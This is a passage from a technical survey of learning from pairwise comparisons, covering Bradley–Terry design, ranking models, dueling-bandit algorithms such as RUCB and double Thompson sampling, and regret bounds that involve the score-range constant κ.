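Statisticians picture a set of comparisons as a graph, with a point for each option and a line between any two that a rater has compared. When each option has its own score and no features, M depends only on this graph and the slopes. Each line's weight in M is proportional to the number of comparisons between its two options times the local slope.

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) studied which pairs are best to compare when the score range is fixed. With m options and n comparisons, the smallest total squared error that a learner can guarantee scales as m²/n. Comparing every pair equally often achieves this rate, as does a star, in which one option is compared with all the others. The rate is at least m³/n for a path, in which each option is compared only with its neighbours. The same holds for two groups in which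 every pair within each group is compared but only one pair links the groups.

The result for paths concerns chains with too many steps, so it doesn't contradict the chain example. When the range is fixed, adding options to a path makes each step smaller, and the errors of all the steps add up. For 50 evenly matched options, the path has 17 times the total squared error of the design that compares every pair, while the star has about twice. In the table above, ten steps are also worse than none for a gap of 6. A learner building a chain should therefore skip options so that each step covers a gap of about 2.4. The star has the opposite weakness, because when scores range widely, many options are far from the one in the middle.

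Shah and colleagues also compared pairwise answers with noisy numerical ratings. For a fixed score range, the errors from the two methods shrink at the same rate in m and n and differ only by a constant factor, even though a pairwise answer is a single bit. That constant depends on the range, and the worst-case error from comparisons is unbounded if the range is.

The graph also affects whether finite estimates exist. The 1957 condition requires that, however the options are split into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. A planner can check this only after the answers are in. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a condition that a planner can check in advance, given rough scores. If the second-smallest eigenvalue of M is at least 2 log m, finite estimates exist with probability at least 1 −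 2/√m. This eigenvalue is the information about the worst-covered contrast between options. (The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, since adding a constant to every score changes nothing.)

With 100 players who all meet once, a simple version of the condition guarantees finite estimates with at least 80% probability if the score range is at most about 2.1. With ten meetings per pair, the limit rises only to about 4.7. This version assumes that every pair is as far apart as the best and worst players, so the limit can be higher in real tournaments.

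### How the score range enters error bounds

Proofs about whole learning methods often include a constant κ, which is one divided by the smallest local slope in the problem. For a score range R, it is

κ = 1/σ'(R) = e^R + 2 + e^(−R)

This is about 405 for a range of 6 and 22,028 for a range of 10, the same numbers as for direct comparisons in the chain example. In the work of Zhu and colleagues, the bound on the squared error of the estimated weights is proportional to κ²m/n, apart from terms for the confidence level and for regularisation. (Their result for pairs prints half the range in the exponent, but their result for rankings has the full range, which matches the largest possible gap.)

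The bound contains κ because the proof replaces the slope of every comparison with the smallest possible slope. It therefore holds even if the data consist entirely of the most lopsided pairs. A learner whose comparisons mostly have small gaps can do much better, but a bound of this form does not reflect this.

Bong and Rinaldo show how much the choice of pairs can matter. They consider m options with scores evenly spaced over a range R, and compare each option only with those up to W places away in the ranking, so the largest score gap in any comparison is g = RW/m. The earlier bound of Shah and colleagues contains a factor of e^(2R), while Bong and Rinaldo's has e^(2g). For 100 options with a range of 10 and comparisons up to 25 places apart, the factor falls from about 485 million to 148.

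Narrowing the band can also increase the error bound, because it makes the graph more like a path. For a fixed total number of comparisons and a narrow band, the bound is proportional to (R/g)²e^(2g)m²/n. If g stays fixed while R grows, the bound grows only with R², as in the chain example. In simulations with 100 options, the actual error followed the new bound more closely than the old one, both when the range widened and when the band narrowed. A band design requires some idea of the ranking beforehand. Bong and Rinaldo suggest that a learner could keep updating the band from its latest estimates, but they leave the theory of that procedure open.

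### Learning only the direction of each preference

Predicting which option wins doesn't require a precise estimate of every gap. If a learner estimates one gap as 3 and another as 0.1, each with a margin of error of 1, only the first estimate is precise enough to show the gap's direction. D-optimal design ignores this difference because it selects comparisons only to estimate the weights precisely.

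Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, replace the determinant with an objective for getting the direction of every pair in a pool right. They divide the variance of each estimated gap by the square of the gap and look for the mix of questions that makes the largest ratio as small as possible:

ρ* = min over mixes of the max over pairs z of zᵀM⁻¹z/(θ·z)²

Here M is the average information per comparison. If ρ* is 100, a learner using the best mix needs 100 comparisons to bring every standard error down to the size of its gap, and several times more to be confident of each gap's direction.

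Their algorithm can't calculate this mix directly because θ is unknown. It starts with a warm-up that covers all directions, then works in rounds, with a smaller error margin in each. After each round it sets aside the pairs whose estimated gaps exceed the margin and chooses the next questions based on the remaining pairs. At the end it repeats all the questions from these rounds and fits the final model to the new answers, because the confidence formula is valid only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers used in the fit.

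The paper proves that, with high probability, the final model gets every direction right. The number of labels is at most ρ* times logarithmic factors, plus terms that include the warm-up. The paper also proves a lower bound for any method that is reliable on all problems of this kind. Apart from constants and logarithms, ρ* exceeds this lower bound by a factor of at most κ/8, where the range used in κ is now the largest gap in the pool. This factor is 1.2 for a range of 2, 51 for a range of 6 and about 2,750 for a range of 10. The result is therefore close to optimal only when the pool has no very large gaps.

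The warm-up is a bigger practical problem. The paper's synthetic experiment has 100 pairs, 15 features and gaps of up to 1. For an error probability of 5%, the warm-up formula requires more than six million labels. The experiment uses a modified version that starts with 75.

Zhao and Jun also propose a simple greedy rule. The learner subtracts the size of each pair's estimated gap from the half-width of its confidence interval, then asks about the pair with the largest result. It stops asking about a pair once that pair's interval no longer contains zero. They analyse a case with m unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule based on width alone needs on the order of m/ε² labels, because the learner keeps asking about every pair until the hardest one is settled. The greedy rule needs on the order of m + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000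 labels for the width rule and 200 for the greedy rule, before constants and logarithms. They have no comparable guarantee for the greedy rule in general.

In the synthetic experiment, 40 of the 100 pairs had very small gaps and all differed in the same direction, apart from a small component shared with the other pairs. After 20,000 labels, the modified algorithm had determined which item was preferred in more pairs than any of five other methods. Uncertainty sampling, which always selects the pair with the smallest estimated gap, did worst. It used its labels on the 40 hard pairs and covered the other directions poorly. The greedy rule also outperformed the same five methods in tests on a pool of human-labelled chatbot answers.

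However, getting every direction right can require many labels. The number grows with 1/ε² for the closest pair, and the theory excludes exact ties because no number of labels would settle them. If the learner only needs to produce good answers, mistakes about near-ties make those answers only slightly worse.

### Showing more than two options

A rater who sees k options can either pick the best one or rank them all. The usual model for both is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry. In this model, the probability of picking an option is proportional to e raised to its score, and a ranking is a series of such picks, each from the options that remain.

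For evenly matched options, we can calculate how many separate pairwise comparisons give as much information about the scores as one answer of each type.

| Options shown | Pairs in a full ranking | Value of picking the best | Value of a full ranking | Value of a ranking split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 36 | 1.8 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

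Picking the best option always gives a learner less information than two pairwise comparisons, however many options the rater sees. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' proof that, when the number of options shown is limited, showing more changes the error only by a constant factor. A full ranking gives much more information, but far less than its pairs would if they were independent. If A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. This dependence helps explain why InstructGPT's reward model overfit.

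The last column applies when the learner splits each ranking into pairs and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method also converges to the correct weights, but with enough data it is less precise than fitting the probability of the whole ranking. In the table, the whole-ranking method gets 6% more information from rankings of four options and 14% more from rankings of nine. For limited data, their bound on the squared error is worse for the whole-ranking method, by an extra factor of k⁴, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

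Rankings have a further advantage when one option is far ahead. If A is much better than B and C, a rater who picks only the best will nearly always choose A, and these choices give the learner almost no information about B and C. A full ranking also includes the choice between B and C, which may be close.

These figures are calculated per answer, not per hour of work, and on the assumption that raters judge nine options as consistently as two. Shah and colleagues expect noise to increase with the number of options, and cite advice from psychology to show raters no more than seven. Ranking four options also takes longer than comparing two. If it takes more than 3.8 times as long, separate pairwise comparisons use a rater's time better, at least when the options are evenly matched.

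## Theory of dueling bandits with a fixed list of options

In the designs described so far, no comparison does more harm than another. A search company that tests ranking methods on its own users has a different problem, because a comparison that includes a bad method gives those users bad results. Yue and Joachims (2009) stated this problem mathematically and named it in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to find the best one while paying to play the others.

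Yue and Joachims used comparisons because expert ratings of search results are expensive and don't account for who is searching, and clicks alone are a poor measure of quality because users tend to click on the top results regardless. A search engine can compare two methods more reliably by mixing their results in one list and seeing which method's results get more clicks.

*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, studies a learner that chooses from a fixed list of K options rather than a continuous space of ranking methods. Its example is a search engine for a company's internal documents, which comes with several built-in ranking methods and has to find the one that suits a new customer. In each round the learner picks two options, possibly the same one twice, and sees only which wins.

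### Three measures of regret

The margin of one option over another is its probability of winning minus ½. Strong regret in a round is the sum of the best option's margins over the two options shown. Average regret is half of that sum, and weak regret is the smaller of the two margins. The learner tries to keep total regret over T rounds low. The table gives the regret per round when option A beats both B and C 70% of the time.

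| Options shown | Strong regret | Average regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Average regret suits a search engine whose users get a mixture of both rankings. Weak regret is more suitable if people see both options and use only the better one. The figures below are for average regret unless stated otherwise.

### Which option is best

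Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best option, which has the highest score, beats every other option more than half the time. An option that does this is called a Condorcet winner, and it can exist even if the other options beat one another in a circle. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, checked how often subsets of 64 simple ranking methods for web search had a Condorcet winner. At every subset size, more than 97% of the subsets did. The share of subsets in which all the methods fell into a consistent order dropped rapidly as the subsets grew.

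If there is no Condorcet winner, a common substitute is the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others. Several options can tie. In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one other, so all three are Copeland winners and no choice causes any regret by this standard.

Another candidate is the Borda winner, the option with the highest average probability of beating a randomly chosen rival. It can differ from the Condorcet winner. Suppose A beats each of its four rivals 50.1% of the time, and one of those rivals, B, always beats the other three. A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner because its average is 87.5%, compared with 50.1% for A. Zoghi and colleagues prefer the Condorcet winner because users would choose it in a direct comparison, but B seems the more sensible choice in an example this extreme.

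Looking for the Borda winner also leads to high regret, because the learner has to show weak options to find out how well the others do against them. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) shows that on the hardest problems this regret grows with the number of rounds T as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, that is 10,000 before constant factors.

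### The cost of close pairs

Suppose A is the best option and beats B by a margin Δ. A learner that settles on the wrong option pays for the mistake in every later round, so it needs to reduce the probability of a wrong decision to about 1/T. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes at most

n = log T/(2Δ²)

comparisons. Each of them adds only Δ/2 to the regret, so the total regret due to B is log T/(4Δ). If the margin halves, the number of comparisons quadruples but the regret only doubles.

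The next table gives the figures for a million rounds. It replaces 2Δ² with a more exact quantity, D(p) = p log 2p + (1 − p) log 2(1 − p), where p is the probability that A wins. D(p) is the entropy of a fair coin toss minus the entropy of the answer, in nats.

| A beats B | Score gap | Comparisons needed | Regret due to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 69,073 | 345 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 2,758 | 69 |
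| 60% | 0.41 | 686 | 34 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 168 | 17 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 38 | 7.5 |
| 100% | unlimited | 20 | 5 |

At a score gap of 0.2, the learner needs more than the 604 comparisons calculated earlier because its error rate must be at most about one in a million, instead of one in 20.

The regret from a close rival is also limited, because each comparison between two nearly equal options adds little. Comparing A with B in all T rounds gives a total regret of ΔT/2. Over a million rounds, the rival that causes the most regret is therefore one that loses by about a quarter of a percentage point, and the regret is roughly 1,300.

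Determining which of two closely matched options is better adds much more regret when neither is the best. Take the three options from the regret table and suppose that B beats C 51% of the time. If the learner compares B and C with A, it needs about 168 comparisons for each, for a total regret of about 34, and never has to find out whether B is better than C. A knockout tournament that begins with B against C would need 69,000 comparisons to settle that match with the same confidence. Each would add 0.2 to the regret, for a total of about 13,800. For this reason, Yue and colleagues warn against older tournament methods, which minimise the number of comparisons rather than the regret.

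Their own algorithm keeps a favourite and compares it with every remaining option in turn. An option drops out once the learner is confident enough that the favourite beats it. If the learner becomes equally confident that an option beats the favourite, that option becomes the new favourite, and every option that was trailing the old one drops out. The expected regret is proportional to K log T/Δ, where Δ is now the best option's margin over the runner-up. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor on all such problems. However, the learner must know T in advance, and the win probabilities must satisfy two consistency conditions. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both, but real preferences often don't.

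### Comparing an option with itself

The learner can stop adding regret only by comparing the best option with itself, which in practice means using that option. The answer has zero information gain, as with any pair of identical options.

This creates a difficulty that ordinary bandit problems don't have. A gambler who keeps playing the same slot machine learns more about its payout, but a learner that keeps comparing B with itself incurs regret in every round and gets no evidence that A is better. So the learner should compare an option with itself only when it is confident that no other option would beat it.

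### Relative upper confidence bound

Zoghi and colleagues handle this with an optimistic algorithm, relative upper confidence bound (RUCB). It assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists and doesn't need T as an input. In round t, it works as follows.

1. For every ordered pair of options, the learner calculates an upper bound on the probability that the first beats the second. This is the observed win rate plus √(α log t/n), where n is the number of comparisons between them and α is a constant, set to 0.51 in the experiments. An option's bound against itself is exactly ½.
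2. An option is a possible champion if its upper bounds against all the others are at least ½. The learner picks one of these at random.
3. As challenger, it picks the option with the highest upper bound on the probability of beating the champion.
4. It compares the two and records the result.

The challenger is the option with the highest upper bound on its probability of beating the champion. The champion can be its own challenger only if every other option's upper bound against it has fallen to ½ or below. Using optimistic bounds therefore makes it easy for an option to become champion but hard for it to be its own challenger.

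Suppose that after 200 rounds B has won 27 of its 90 comparisons with A, and C has won 15 of 50. B's upper bound against A is 0.30 + 0.17 = 0.47, so B is no longer a possible champion. C's is 0.30 + 0.23 = 0.53, so C still is. Whichever of A and C the learner picks as champion, the other is the challenger, so it compares A with C, the only pair whose results can still change which option it considers best. If C keeps winning 30% of the time, its bound falls below ½ after about 20 more comparisons, and the learner then compares A with itself. The bonus grows slowly with log t, so the learner occasionally checks B and C again. By the millionth round it would have compared each with A about 176 times, close to the 168 in the table.

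The proof bounds how often the learner compares any two options. For B and C, the bound depends on how clearly each loses to A, not on how close they are to each other, so RUCB avoids the problem with the tournament. The original bound on total regret grows as K² log T because it sums over all pairs. A later version with an extra random step has a bound that grows as K log T.

In simulations, RUCB accumulated between a fifth and a tenth of the regret of the best earlier method. Zoghi and colleagues drew the outcome of each comparison from a table of win probabilities, estimated from 4,000 simulated comparisons of each pair of ranking methods. The results therefore show how RUCB performs when preferences stay fixed, not how live users would respond.

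### Double Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933, uses random draws instead of optimistic estimates. The learner draws a set of values from its current beliefs and acts as if they were true. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) adapts this method to comparisons by drawing twice in each round.

1. The learner uses upper bounds like those in RUCB to count how many rivals each option might beat, and keeps only the options with the highest count.
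2. For every pair, it draws a win probability from a beta distribution based on the wins and losses so far. Its champion is the kept option that beats the most rivals in this draw.
3. It makes a new draw for each option's probability of beating the champion, with the champion's probability against itself fixed at ½. It excludes options that it is already confident would beat the champion, because those comparisons would teach it little.
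4. The challenger is the option with the highest new value. If no value exceeds ½, the champion faces itself.

Step 3 needs a new draw. With only two options, a learner that reused the first draw would pick the winner of that draw as champion, find the other option's value below ½, and compare the champion with itself. It would do this in every round and never learn anything. With separate draws, an option whose value is still uncertain can lose the first draw and win the second.

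With the record from the RUCB example, A is almost certain to be the champion. A draw from the beta distribution for C's probability of beating A exceeds ½ only 0.23% of the time, so the learner would compare A with C about once in 430 rounds and otherwise compare A with itself. RUCB would compare A with C immediately.

If A narrowly beats every other option, and B loses to A but beats the rest by a wide margin, B tends to win more matches in the random draws. Without the upper bounds in step 1, the learner could therefore keep choosing B for a long time. Once the learner has compared A and B often enough, B's upper bound against A falls below ½. B then has one fewer possible win than A, so step 1 excludes it.

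Wu and Liu prove that with a Condorcet winner and no exact ties, regret grows at most as K log T + K² log log T. For problems with only Copeland winners, they prove a bound of order K² log T. In simulations where the options were five ranking methods, their algorithm had lower regret than RUCB and the other algorithms they tested when a Condorcet winner existed. Without one, the plain version spread its choices over three Copeland winners and did worse than one competing algorithm. A variant that breaks ties by estimated regret did better than that algorithm.

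### The lower bound

Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, worked out the smallest possible regret, including the constant. Let option 1 be the Condorcet winner, Δᵢ its margin over option i (so Δ₁ = 0), and pᵢⱼ the probability that i beats j. For large T, the regret is at least

log T × Σᵢ minⱼ (Δᵢ + Δⱼ)/(2D(pᵢⱼ))

where the sum runs over all options except the winner, and the minimum over the options j that beat i. To rule out option i, the learner has to compare it with something that beats it. It needs log T/D(pᵢⱼ) comparisons with j, each costing (Δᵢ + Δⱼ)/2, and the bound uses the cheapest j. It applies to any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on all problems with a Condorcet winner. Without this condition, an algorithm that always shows option 1 would have no regret on this particular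 problem.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a learner always adds the least regret by ruling out options through comparisons with the best one, which beats each rival by the widest margin and adds no regret of its own. Without that model, comparing the rivals with one another can add less regret. Komiyama and colleagues give an example in which option 1 beats each of three rivals 60% of the time, and each rival beats the next in a circle 90% of the time. Over a million rounds, ruling out the rivals adds about 103 in regret if the learner compares them with option 1, and about 11 if it compares them with one another.

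They also designed algorithms to reach the bound. For each option, the learner adds up the evidence from opponents that have beaten it more than half the time, and keeps comparing the option only while this evidence is weak enough that the option could still be the winner. One version, RMED2FH, first estimates which opponent would rule out each option with the least regret. It provably meets the bound but needs T in advance. A simpler version, RMED1, normally uses the current favourite as the opponent. It meets the bound whenever the true winner is the opponent that rules out each other option with the least regret. In simulations, RMED1 had less than half the regret of RUCB on every data set except the circular example.

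The bound stays the same even if the learner knows that the options have a consistent order, but it depends on preferences staying fixed. If an adversary can change the win probabilities from round to round while the same option remains the Condorcet winner, *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives a lower bound of order √(KT) on the worst-case regret.

Weak regret need not grow with log T, because the learner can test any rival against the best option without adding regret and never has to compare the best option with itself. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) analyses a simple rule in which the winner of each match stays on to face a new opponent. However long the process runs, the rule's total expected weak regret is at most of order K log K if the options have a consistent order, and at most of order K² if there is only a Condorcet winner.

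### Ranking with and without a link

None of these algorithms uses the sigmoid link. They estimate each pair's win probability separately instead of fitting scores. In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) asked how much knowing the link could reduce the number of comparisons a learner needs. They counted the comparisons needed to rank the options or find the top few, rather than measuring regret.

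Their algorithm makes no assumption about the link. In each round, it compares every unplaced option with a randomly chosen opponent and updates the option's win rate. Once an option's confidence interval makes its group clear, such as the top ten, the learner places it there and stops testing it. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of comparisons is the sum over options of 1/g², where g is the distance between the option's average win probability and the nearest one across a group boundary. If neighbouring options are about 1/K apart, this total is of order K², while a learner that fixes its comparisons in advance needs order K³.

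They then proved a lower bound for learners that know the link exactly. The bound contains the same sum, multiplied by a constant that depends on how close the win probabilities come to 0 and 1 and on the ratio of the smallest local slope to the largest. For the sigmoid link, the constant is 0.164 if all win probabilities lie between 37.5% and 62.5%, and 0.07 if they lie between 25% and 75%. When win probabilities stay within such limits, knowing the link can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a constant and a logarithmic factor.

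This is because each option has its own score, which affects only the outcome probabilities of comparisons involving that option. The learner therefore still needs enough of those comparisons to place the option, however much it knows about the curve.

The result is weak when the score range is wide. For a range of 6, the same formula gives a constant of about 0.00000012, which does not rule out a method that needs far fewer comparisons. Heckel and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the better option always wins. Finding the top option is then a sorting problem, and a method that exploits this needs on the order of K log K comparisons, while theirs needs K² log K. For 1,000 options, that is about 7,000 against 7 million, ignoring constants. Their algorithm needs more because it compares options with random opponents, and two neighbours in the ranking have almost the same average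 win rate, although a single direct comparison would show which is better.

Simulations with ten options agreed with the theory. The link-free algorithm used fewer comparisons than two methods designed for Bradley–Terry data, except when the largest win probability was very close to 1. When Heckel and colleagues replaced some of the win probabilities with random numbers, the other two methods often returned the wrong option, while the link-free algorithm stayed accurate. The test somewhat favours the link-free algorithm, because they define the correct answer by average win rate, which is what that algorithm estimates.

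The link mattered much more in the earlier calculations because the learner had to find the size of a gap, which it can't get from win rates without assuming a link. The link also matters when options share features, because one comparison then changes the estimated scores of many options at once.

The link also matters when regret is measured in scores. In win probability, the margin can't exceed ½, so showing the best option beside one that is 10 points worse adds at most 0.25 to regret, barely more than the 0.19 for one that is 2 points worse. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) defines average regret by the scores, which makes these values 5 and 1. Very bad options can then add much more regret, and many guarantees for such problems contain the constant κ, which grows exponentially with the score range.

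## Theory of exploration when score gaps are large

An online shop that recommends products can't test every product against every other, because there are too many and the best one depends on the customer. Chatbot training has the same problem with responses and prompts. The usual solution is to let scores depend on features, so that one comparison is evidence about many options. In each round the learner sees a context, such as a customer or a prompt, and then picks two options to compare. Regret here is measured in scores, not win probabilities.

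### How κ enters a regret bound

A comparison is evidence about a choice probability, but regret depends on scores. To convert a small error in the probability into an error in the score gap, we divide by the local slope:

error in score gap ≈ error in choice probability / σ'(d)

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the probability corresponds to an error of 0.004 in the gap if the options are evenly matched, and about 0.4 if the gap is 6. A proof that has to cover every possible pair can divide by the smallest slope in the problem, which is the same as multiplying by κ. The resulting regret bound is of order

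κm√T

where m is the number of features (papers usually write d) and T the number of rounds. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute bounds of this form to two algorithms for scores that are weighted sums of features. Saha's, from 2021, keeps a set of options that could still be the best and compares the most informative pair among them. The algorithm of Bengs and colleagues, from 2022, picks the option with the highest estimated score and then a strong challenger.

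For a score range of 10 and ten features, the bound is about 220,000√T. Regret can't exceed 10 per round, so the bound is uninformative for about the first 485 million rounds. According to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, κ appears in the design of these algorithms as well as in the proofs, and increases their regret in practice.

As a learner improves, it stops comparing excellent options with terrible ones, so few of its rounds have the smallest slope. In 2025, Di and colleagues used this fact to remove κ from the √T term when scores are weighted sums of features. Their method weights each comparison by its estimated slope. Two papers from 2026 extend the result to much broader classes of score functions.

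### Near-optimal options are close together

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, start by observing that the score gap between the two options shown can never exceed s, their combined shortfall from the best score. This shortfall is the round's strong regret measured in scores. If the options are 0.4 and 0.1 points below the best, for example, s is 0.5 and the gap is 0.3. The bound holds because both options lie between the best score and a point s below it. When s is at most 0.5, the local slope is therefore at least 0.235, close to its maximum of 0.25, however wide the score range is.

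The shortfall of only one option gives no such guarantee. If the learner shows the best option beside one that is 10 points worse, the better option has no shortfall, but the slope is 0.000045, so the learner gains almost no information from the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a learner should control the quality of both options even if users will see only one of them.

Their algorithm, SI-CDB, works as follows in each round.

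1. The learner fits a score function to all the comparisons so far by minimising the log-loss. Its favourite is the option with the highest fitted score.
2. It treats a score function as plausible if its total log-loss is within a set margin of the minimum.
3. For each possible challenger, it finds the plausible scores that are most favourable to the challenger relative to the favourite. It takes the amount by which these scores reduce the fitted gap, doubles it, and adds the challenger's fitted score. The challenger with the highest total is selected.
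4. It compares the favourite with the challenger and records the result.

The doubling in step 3 makes the proof work. Let d be the true gap between the favourite and the challenger, d_fit the fitted gap, and d_opt the gap under the optimistic scores from step 3. With high probability, the true scores are among the plausible ones. The learner could therefore have chosen the truly best option as challenger, together with the true scores, so the total for its actual choice must be at least as high. Since the favourite also has the highest fitted score, a few lines of algebra give

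s ≤ |d_fit − d| + 2|d − d_opt|

Both terms on the right are errors about the pair the learner compares, and neither involves the unknown best option. If the learner shows bad options, at least one of its two models must be wrong about the gap between those options.

The proof then divides the rounds by whether both models' estimates of the gap are within a threshold u of the true gap. In rounds where they are, the inequality shows that s is at most 3u, so the true gap is at most 3u and the gaps in both models are at most 4u. With u = 0.25, for example, these gaps are all at most 1 and the slope is at least 0.197. Converting probabilities into scores then multiplies errors by at most about 5, compared with up to 22,028 for a score range of 10. The total regret from these rounds grows with √T.

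In the remaining rounds, at least one model is wrong about the gap by more than u. The slope may be tiny in these rounds, so the proof bounds their number instead. Even in the flattest part of the curve, an error of u adds at least u²/(2κ) to the model's expected log-loss. Because both models must also fit the earlier comparisons, the number of such rounds is at most of order κ/u², times factors for the complexity of the score functions and log T.

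Complexity here means a version of the eluder dimension. Roughly speaking, this is the length of the longest series of questions in which some score function can fit all the earlier answers and still be clearly wrong about the next one. For weighted sums of m features it is of order m, ignoring logarithms, and the full bound on the combined shortfall is of order

m√(RT) + κ²m²R²

The √T term no longer contains κ. The other term contains κ² because the estimate of the eluder dimension for weighted sums holds only for very small errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore set u to 1/√κ, which is 0.007 for a range of 10. For other classes of score functions, the √T term is free of κ only if the eluder dimension is also free of κ.

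### Choosing both options together

Ben Yahmed and colleagues reach a similar result with an algorithm called GINOP, which doesn't start from a favourite. It considers all pairs and picks the one with the largest value of

fitted score of one option + fitted score of the other + width of the range of plausible gaps

The width is zero when an option is compared with itself, so the learner has a reason to compare different options while it is unsure about the gaps. The table applies both rules to four options with fitted scores of 5 for A, 4 for B, and −2 for both C and D, and shows only pairs that include A.

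| Pair | Fitted gap | Plausible gaps | Total in SI-CDB | Total in GINOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| A and B | 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 7 | 12 |
| A and C | 7 | 4 to 10 | 4 | 9 |
| A and D | 7 | 1 to 13 | 10 | 15 |

Under both rules, the learner picks A and D from these pairs, even though D is behind A under all plausible scores. Once the learner has narrowed D's range to the width of C's, it moves on to B. In both algorithms, the learner can compare A with a rival as long as some plausible scores give A less than half its fitted lead over that rival. For GINOP, this assumes that the fitted lead is in the middle of the plausible range. The learner can therefore spend rounds on options it already knows are not the best.

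GINOP's rule ensures that the average regret in a round is no larger than the width for the chosen pair. The gap between the two options is at most twice their average regret, so the slope can be small only in rounds with high regret. This lets the proof write total regret in terms of itself and solve the resulting inequality. For weighted sums of features, the answer is of order

m√(T/σ'(0)) + κm³ = 2m√T + κm³

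The first term uses the slope at a gap of zero, because the ideal pair is the best option compared with itself. Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that no algorithm can have regret below order m√T, so the first term can be improved only by constant and logarithmic factors. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons can be as statistically efficient as direct but noisy observations of the scores.

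Their experiments compare GINOP with eight other algorithms in three settings, using 30 options and averaging over 20 runs of 2,000 rounds. GINOP had lower regret than all of them except MR-LPF, which also avoids κ and did about equally well. However, two of the settings involve little saturation. In the linear setting, the scores lie between −2 and 2, and since the options are random, the largest gap would typically be at most about 2.6. In the neural network setting, the scores lie between −1 and 1. Only the setting that included MR-LPF had wide gaps, of up to about 12 if the scores follow the printed formula.

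The guarantee also gives no useful bound on regret for runs this short. In the linear setting with ten features, κm³ is about 57,000, but regret over 2,000 rounds can't exceed 8,000. The theorem's margin for plausible scores is at least 5,260 in this setting. A model that gives every option the same score has a total log-loss of 1,386 after 2,000 comparisons, so a learner using that margin couldn't rule out that all options are equally good. To learn anything in 2,000 rounds, it would need a much smaller margin than the theorem covers.

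### Comparisons and yes-or-no answers

The argument depends on the learner being able to choose what an option is compared with. In an ordinary logistic bandit, the learner shows a single option and gets a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a customer clicks. The probability of a yes is σ(score). If the best option has a score of 6, customers accept it 99.75% of the time, and the slope of σ at that score is only 0.0025. The learner therefore learns less from each answer as its choices improve. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Liu and colleagues that the options with the highest reward need not be the most informative in this problem. To learn quickly, the learner may have to show options that customers often reject.

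With comparisons, the learner can instead show the best option beside another good one, where the logistic curve's slope is close to its maximum. By the conversion Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe, a logistic bandit's regret on the score scale grows as m√(T/s), where s is the slope at the best option. For a best score of 6, that is about 20m√T, versus 2m√T with comparisons.

If regret is measured in acceptances instead of scores, the logistic bandit's bound is of order m√(slope × T). A flat curve then reduces regret, because customers accept all the good options almost equally often. Which form of feedback has lower regret therefore depends on whether the difference between a score of 6 and a score of 8 matters.

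### What remains of κ

In both new bounds, κ now appears in a term that hardly grows with T. For a score range of 10 and ten features, ignoring logarithms and unstated constants, GINOP's bound is 20√T + 22 million. The √T term becomes the larger one only after 1.2 trillion rounds (4.9 trillion without the factor of 2 in 2m√T). SI-CDB's bound is about 22√T + 1.2 trillion, and its √T term becomes the larger one after about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. SI-CDB's bound is higher than the older κm√T until about 30 trillion rounds. By comparison, InstructGPT's developers collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts.

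A constant term adds less to the average regret as the number of rounds grows. GINOP's bound implies an average regret below 0.1 per round after about 220 million rounds, long before the √T term becomes the larger term. The older bound requires about 4.9 trillion rounds. Even 220 million comparisons is far more than anyone would collect from paid raters.

These are upper bounds, and a learner may do much better. Suppose D is the only rival that SI-CDB is unsure about, the score range R is 10, and D loses every comparison with A. The fitted gap is then 10, and the learner stops showing D once no plausible gap is below 5. Each loss by D adds 0.0067 to the log-loss of a model with a gap of 5, so with a log-loss margin of 5, D drops out after about 750 comparisons. This number grows with e^(R/2), which is about √κ. The bounds also have to cover harder problems, in which many options share features.

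We can therefore accept that saturation doesn't affect how fast regret grows in the long run. But when the score range is wide, the guarantees still allow very high regret early on, and most projects can't collect enough comparisons to get past this early phase.

### Exploration in language models

GINOP has to search over all pairs of options, and SI-CDB over all challengers and plausible score functions. Neither search is feasible with the enormous number of responses a language model can write. Zhang and colleagues suggest approximations based on gradient updates, but their guarantees assume an exact search. Methods designed for language models instead change how the policy is trained and then draw responses from it.

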